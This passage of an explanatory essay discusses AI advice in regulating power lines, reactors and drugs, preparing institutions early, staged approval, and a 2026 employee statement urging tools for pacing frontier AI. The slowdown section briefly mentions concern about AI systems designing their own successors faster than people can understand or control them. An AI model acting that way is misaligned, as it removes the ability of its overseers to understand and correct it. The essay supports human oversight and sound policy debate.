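Officials have no such quick test of whether a reactor will stay safe for forty years, so they would have to rely on the adviser's judgement. A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of serious flaws would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but might still miss 10% if one were a copy of the other. Regulators would therefore need systems from different developers, trained in different ways, and human experts who can tell when all the systems have made the same assumption. Sahai warns against a future in which major decisions rest on reasons that no human community understands. He also accepts that adding a person does not automatically improve a technical decision,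 so the experts would have to do more than formally approve the AI's advice.

Other delays come from disagreements about values. An AI system can estimate how many homes a new power line would serve and how many farms it would cross, but landowners who lose the argument may still want a hearing before officials that voters can remove. Replacing the hearing with an instant AI recommendation would save months, but people who think the process was unfair could take the project to court or vote against the next project.

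To make AI advice fairer, Amodei suggests that anyone facing a legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This would help a landowner challenge a weak forecast. It would also help opponents with money and time file more objections, so officials might need more AI to answer them. AI can greatly shorten the preparation for such decisions, but building trust and legitimacy would still take some minimum time.

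### Preparing institutions in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start preparing before AI research takes off. Their proposals include testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making now, removing rules that keep officials from using advanced AI, and designing institutions early for entirely new questions. Sahai similarly proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people whom governments can call on in groups to study an important discovery.

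Much of the preparation for faster change would be useful even if the acceleration never came. More grid planners and reactor inspectors would shorten today's queues. These experts take years to train, so a government that waited until applications surged would start training them too late.

The main argument against preparing early is Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody knows which discoveries will come, so governments may prepare for the wrong ones. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He warns that when a company fixes its requirements early, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while the largest risks are left out. General skills and spare staff are safer investments than detailed rules for technologies that don't exist yet, though legislators may struggle to justify paying people who are waiting for work.

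### Approving projects faster, with safeguards

Amodei would regulate AI itself more strictly than the products it helps to invent. He would require powerful AI models to pass independent tests before release. But he wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI simulation in place of a slow experiment, so that companies can use these simulations as soon as they work.

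An energy regulator could do the same for some tests of materials or grid equipment. This would help a lot where a test is slow and a good simulation exists. But simulations are least reliable for the most unfamiliar designs, as the early searches for battery materials showed. Amodei also runs a company that would profit if AI-designed products reached the market faster, though he acknowledges the risk of ineffective drugs and safety incidents.

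Collingridge advised favoring technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake. Staged approval fits this advice, because a regulator first licenses a small plant, watches how it performs and then allows larger ones. The case for quick approval is much weaker for a terawatt fusion plant than for solar panels, because the plant would be harder to replace than a faulty batch of panels. Staged approval would still take years for any technology that fails slowly.

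### Slowing AI down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, though they are not calling for one yet. They are particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

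Slowing AI would address the cause of uneven acceleration and give every institution more time, so no one would need to predict which one will fail first. Altman has also said that society may need time to protect itself against new AI abilities. People who would lose money from a slowdown are among those asking for one, which makes the request harder to dismiss.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies have not slowed down on their own. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind. American companies and officials particularly fear losing their lead to China. Investors would also resist, because about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. An agreement would need a reliable way to detect cheating, and the statement itself says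 that the tools to pace AI development do not yet exist.

A slowdown could also delay technologies that help the climate. A ten-year pause would add about 0.02°C of warming if it caused a ten-year delay in technologies that prevent 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. That harm is real but small compared with the dangers that worry the signatories, and slower growth in data centres would offset a little of it.

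A pause could delay climate and energy progress even less if the agreement covered only the most advanced systems. Battery researchers and grid operators could keep using existing models, many of which they have barely begun to adopt. The delay would be greater if solving the hardest energy problems requires much more capable AI, as Patel's argument about fields with slow experiments implies.
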